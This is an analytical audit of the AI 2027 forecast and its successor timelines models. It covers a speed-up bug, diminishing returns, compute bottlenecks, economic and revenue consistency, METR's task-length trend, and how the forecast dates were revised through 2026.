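The last point exposed an overcount in the code, which made the whole speed-up grow exponentially when only AI's contribution should have. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the team intended a speed-up of 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Run backwards, the code also implied that researchers in 2022 worked at about 60 percent of normal speed. A commenter suggested letting only AI's part grow exponentially, and in December 2025 the team said it had meant to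 use that formula. The bug made the median date about nine months too early.

A larger error was that the original model ignored diminishing returns to research. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. Lifland corrected this in May 2025, using the same assumption about returns as the Full Takeoff Model. The correction alone moved the median 13 months later in the task-length method and 8 months later in the second method. With the other May changes, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the task-length method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second.

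The team still maintained that a superhuman coder in 2027 was a serious possibility. This was reasonable, since none of these corrections ruled it out.

The second method starts from the date when AI masters the research benchmark and adds the time needed to close seven gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without clear feedback. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasters usually discover new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. Lifland had allowed 5.5 months for unknown gaps, and it would be hard to come up with a better estimate, though this one is easy to criticise.

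### Bottlenecks

The Amdahl's law objection doesn't apply to the later milestones, which leave no research tasks to people. A shortage of computing power for experiments is a better objection. At the milestone with a 25-fold speed-up, research labour rises 900-fold, because there are 30 times as many workers and each is 30 times as fast. If better researchers account for a factor of 2.5 in the speed-up, the extra labour has to supply the remaining factor of 10.

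With equal starting shares for labour and computing power, that requires an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. If λ is 0.5, the required elasticity is about 1.3. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were 2.58 and roughly zero, so the 25-fold figure is plausible under the first estimate but impossible under the second.

### Growth, jobs and money

AI 2027 describes the economy mostly in words. In its scenario, the stock market rises 30 percent in 2026, companies almost stop hiring new programmers by mid-2027, and growth becomes enormous after superintelligence arrives. An auditor can still check whether the economy could look so ordinary in 2027, given the AI capabilities the scenario predicts for that year.

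Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain to have computing power equal to 10 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. With 5 percent of it, the company could run the equivalent of 50,000 researchers working 30 times as fast as the best people. That equals 1.5 million workers, less than 1 percent of the US labour force. Even if every chip did paid work, together they would do the work of 30 million people and raise US output by about 12 percent in the textbook production function. Modest growth and limited job losses in 2027 are therefore consistent with the AI in the scenario, especially since OpenBrain uses much of its computing power for research and training.

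The scenario's explosive growth from 2028 also depends on building robots very quickly. Better algorithms could soon multiply the number of AI workers, but in Jones and Tonetti's formula, even unlimited cognitive work raises output by only 19 to 50 percent when σ is 0.3 to 0.5 and the people it replaces stay idle.

AI 2027 puts the leading company's revenue at about $140 billion in 2027. This is higher than OpenAI's own projections, which reached $125 billion only in 2029, as The Information reported them in spring 2025, but it is close to the revenue trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) puts frontier AI company revenue at about $20 billion a year by December 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. Growth of about 3.5-fold a year would be enough to earn $140 billion over 2027.

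Revenue would not pay for all the chips. Ten million H100s would cost $300 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, so investors would have to cover much of the cost. That is possible, since Wachter and Wachter estimate that five companies will spend $1,090 billion in 2027.

Money is a bigger problem for the forecast's later dates. In the original model, computing power grows half as fast from 2029, and *Comments on AI 2027* argues that even this slower growth is implausible. If that is right, the model's dates for the 2030s are too early, but the scenario itself is unaffected because it ends before the slowdown.

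### How the successor model treats feedback

In December 2025 the team replaced both models with one, the AI Futures Model. It combines human and AI coding, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Together these inputs improve algorithms, with diminishing returns, and better algorithms automate more of the research.

With Lifland's median parameters, the date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, the five years came from:

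- about two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder, including the corrections for diminishing returns and the bug
- about one year from slower growth in computing power and staff
- about one year from counting computing power for experiments as a research input
- about one year from new parameter estimates, mostly for the trend in task length.

Around three of the five years therefore came from feedback and bottlenecks, which an auditor could have checked in April 2025 without new data.

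The later stages are also slower in the new model. In AI 2027's model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before when research taste is the only thing improving, so progress no longer accelerates by itself. Progress still accelerates by itself in 38 percent of simulations, and growth in computing power can speed it up further.

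The choice of curve remains a weak point. Assuming a plain exponential trend in task length delays Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that this choice alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

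*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reduced this dependence by adding two other ways to date full coding automation. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was twofold in August 2026 and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months and put full automation in mid-2028. All three methods gave similar dates, but this is only mildly reassuring because the same people chose the parameters for each.

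The August update also fixed a double-counting error. The model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI, then added AI's speed-up to it. AI Futures Project explains that this assumption was becoming less accurate as AI began to contribute.

### The latest dates

The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes April's shift to earlier dates mainly to faster growth in task length and better coding agents. The "automated coder" milestone, which is slightly less demanding than the superhuman coder, is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

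| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | around the end of 2028 | later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November change followed a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's internal models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. That would mean AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI-driven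 acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

That is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks, METR's 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put AI's speed-up between about 1.1 and 2.5. METR also removed from the public report its evidence that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. The estimate is still better evidence than staff surveys, because it measures how fast the models improve instead of how productive people feel.

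### Predicted and measured pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August the estimate had risen to 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. AI could therefore be behind AI 2027 on most measures but ahead on how much it speeds up research.

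METR's trend in task length allows a more direct test. The length of tasks that models could complete with 50 percent reliability was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. The first two rows of the table apply AI 2027's assumptions to that starting point, without any speed-up from AI research.

| | Doubling time in November 2026 | Task length in November 2026 |
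|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 22 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.5 months | 48 hours |
| METR's measurement | 3.6 months | up to 27 hours |

The length of tasks AI can complete has grown slightly more than steady doubling implies, but much less than the faster-than-exponential curve implies. This comparison is rough because METR now uses newer and harder tasks.

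The recent acceleration could also come from AI's help with research. If AI makes all progress 1.7 times as fast, a 3.6-month doubling time would be about 6.1 months without AI's help, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019–2025. The match may be a coincidence, since the trend had already sped up in 2024, before AI helped much, and the 1.7 figure applies only to Anthropic. But if it isn't, a forecaster who applies the full 1.7-fold speed-up to the 3.6-month doubling time, getting 2.1 months, would be counting the same acceleration twice.

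| Check | Result | Reason or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Clear claims | Passed for capabilities, failed for growth | AI 2027 defines its milestones precisely but describes growth mostly in words |
| Probabilities | Passed | The scenario follows one of the most likely years, not the median |
| Conversion to calendar dates | Passed | The formula closely reproduces the published medians |
| Speed of research after full automation | Depends on an assumption | r is about 4 |
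| Overcounted acceleration | Failed in April 2025, since corrected | The model left out diminishing returns and had a bug in AI's speed-up |
| Faster-than-exponential task length | Depends on an assumption | Longer tasks get easier for reasons other than AI's help with research |
| Bottlenecks | Depends on an assumption | The elasticity between labour and computing power is at least about 0.8 |
| Missing inputs | Failed in April 2025, since corrected | The first model left out computing power for experiments |
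| Economy in 2027 | Passed | There are too few chips for AI to transform output that year |
| Economy from 2028 | Depends on an assumption | Companies can build robots very quickly |
| Money to 2027 | Depends on an assumption | Revenue grows about 3.5-fold a year and investors cover the rest |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Depends on an assumption | METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic is roughly right |
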